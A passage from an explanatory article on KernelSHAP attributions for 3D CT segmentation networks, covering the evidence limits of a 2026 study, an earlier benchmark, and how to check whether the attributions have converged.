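Edin and colleagues instead rescale between the worst and best scores that any removal order could achieve, which gives both models a perfect score of 1. For nine organs, this would need no extra model runs once the user has stored all 512 coalition scores. For 400 blocks, even their faster approximate search, keeping the five best partial orders at every step, would need about 400,000 masked scans to find each limit. At the study's speed, each limit would take more than two weeks.

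### Limits of the evidence

The study tested only eight scans because each explanation took so long, and the researchers call their results preliminary. A small gap, such as 0.834 against 0.811 for true positives, could easily change with more scans. No clinicians assessed the maps, so the study provides no direct evidence that doctors would find organs easier to interpret than regular blocks, though this is plausible.

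Masking with air is another weakness because the network may react to an air-filled hole in place of the liver. The researchers suggest filling hidden regions with realistic tissue instead. Until that is practical, a user could repeat a few explanations with a typical soft-tissue value and check whether the same organs still rank highest.

An earlier CT benchmark was less favourable to KernelSHAP. In *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared it with gradient methods on 32 public scans. They measured faithfulness by hiding random sets of voxels and correlating the drop in the output with the total attribution of those voxels. KernelSHAP scored 0.04 with cubes and 0.16 with organs, while a plain gradient scored 0.38. The gradient took 12 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 71 minutes with cubes and 14 minutes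 with organs.

Gradients have an advantage on this score because KernelSHAP gives every voxel in a cube the same value. KernelSHAP may also have had too few samples. In the supplement to the conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2025) list 512 cubes and 1,000 samples, although the main text mentions about 64 cubes. With 512 cubes and paired sampling, there would be at most 500 equations for 511 unknowns. The low score for cubes is therefore weak evidence about how well KernelSHAP works with enough samples.

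### Four convergence checks

The 2026 study describes four checks for such problems: the condition number of the regression, local accuracy, the change in the coefficients as the sample grows, and the fit on held-out coalitions. It reports no values for any of them, so readers can't tell how well the attributions for several hundred blocks converged. The checks are still worth copying, with some changes.

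The regression matrix depends only on which coalitions are in the sample, so a user can compute its condition number before running the network. This check would reveal a sample with too few equations. The calculation should include the constraint on the sum of the attributions, because the condition number is misleadingly high without it.

The **local accuracy** check tests whether the attributions add up to the right total. KernelSHAP's constraint already guarantees this, so even the two-coalition sample that gave the grass in the dog photograph a value of −0.4 passes. The check can find a programming error, but it can't show whether the estimates have converged.

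**Change in the coefficients.** Two successive estimates share most of their coalitions, so they can agree closely while both are wrong. If the error falls as 1/√m, going from 1,900 to 2,000 coalitions typically changes the attributions by only 23% of the remaining error. Comparing the estimate from the first half of the sample with the final one is a better check, because these typically differ by about as much as the remaining error. With several hundred players, half the sample may contain barely more coalitions than there are coefficients to fit, and the comparison then overstates the error.

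**Fit on held-out coalitions.** Even exact Shapley values can fit held-out coalitions badly. The typical misfit is still useful as an estimate of σ, which the earlier error approximation needs. Suppose there are 400 blocks and the misfit is a tenth of the total they share. After 2,000 coalitions, the typical error per block is about 0.8% of the total, or about three times the average block's share of 0.25%. A few blocks near the target could still stand out, but the order of most others would be noise.

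The user should draw the held-out coalitions with KernelSHAP's own probabilities and, with paired sampling, hold out both members of a pair. If the user holds out only one, the regression has already used the same equation from the other, and the misfit will look too small.
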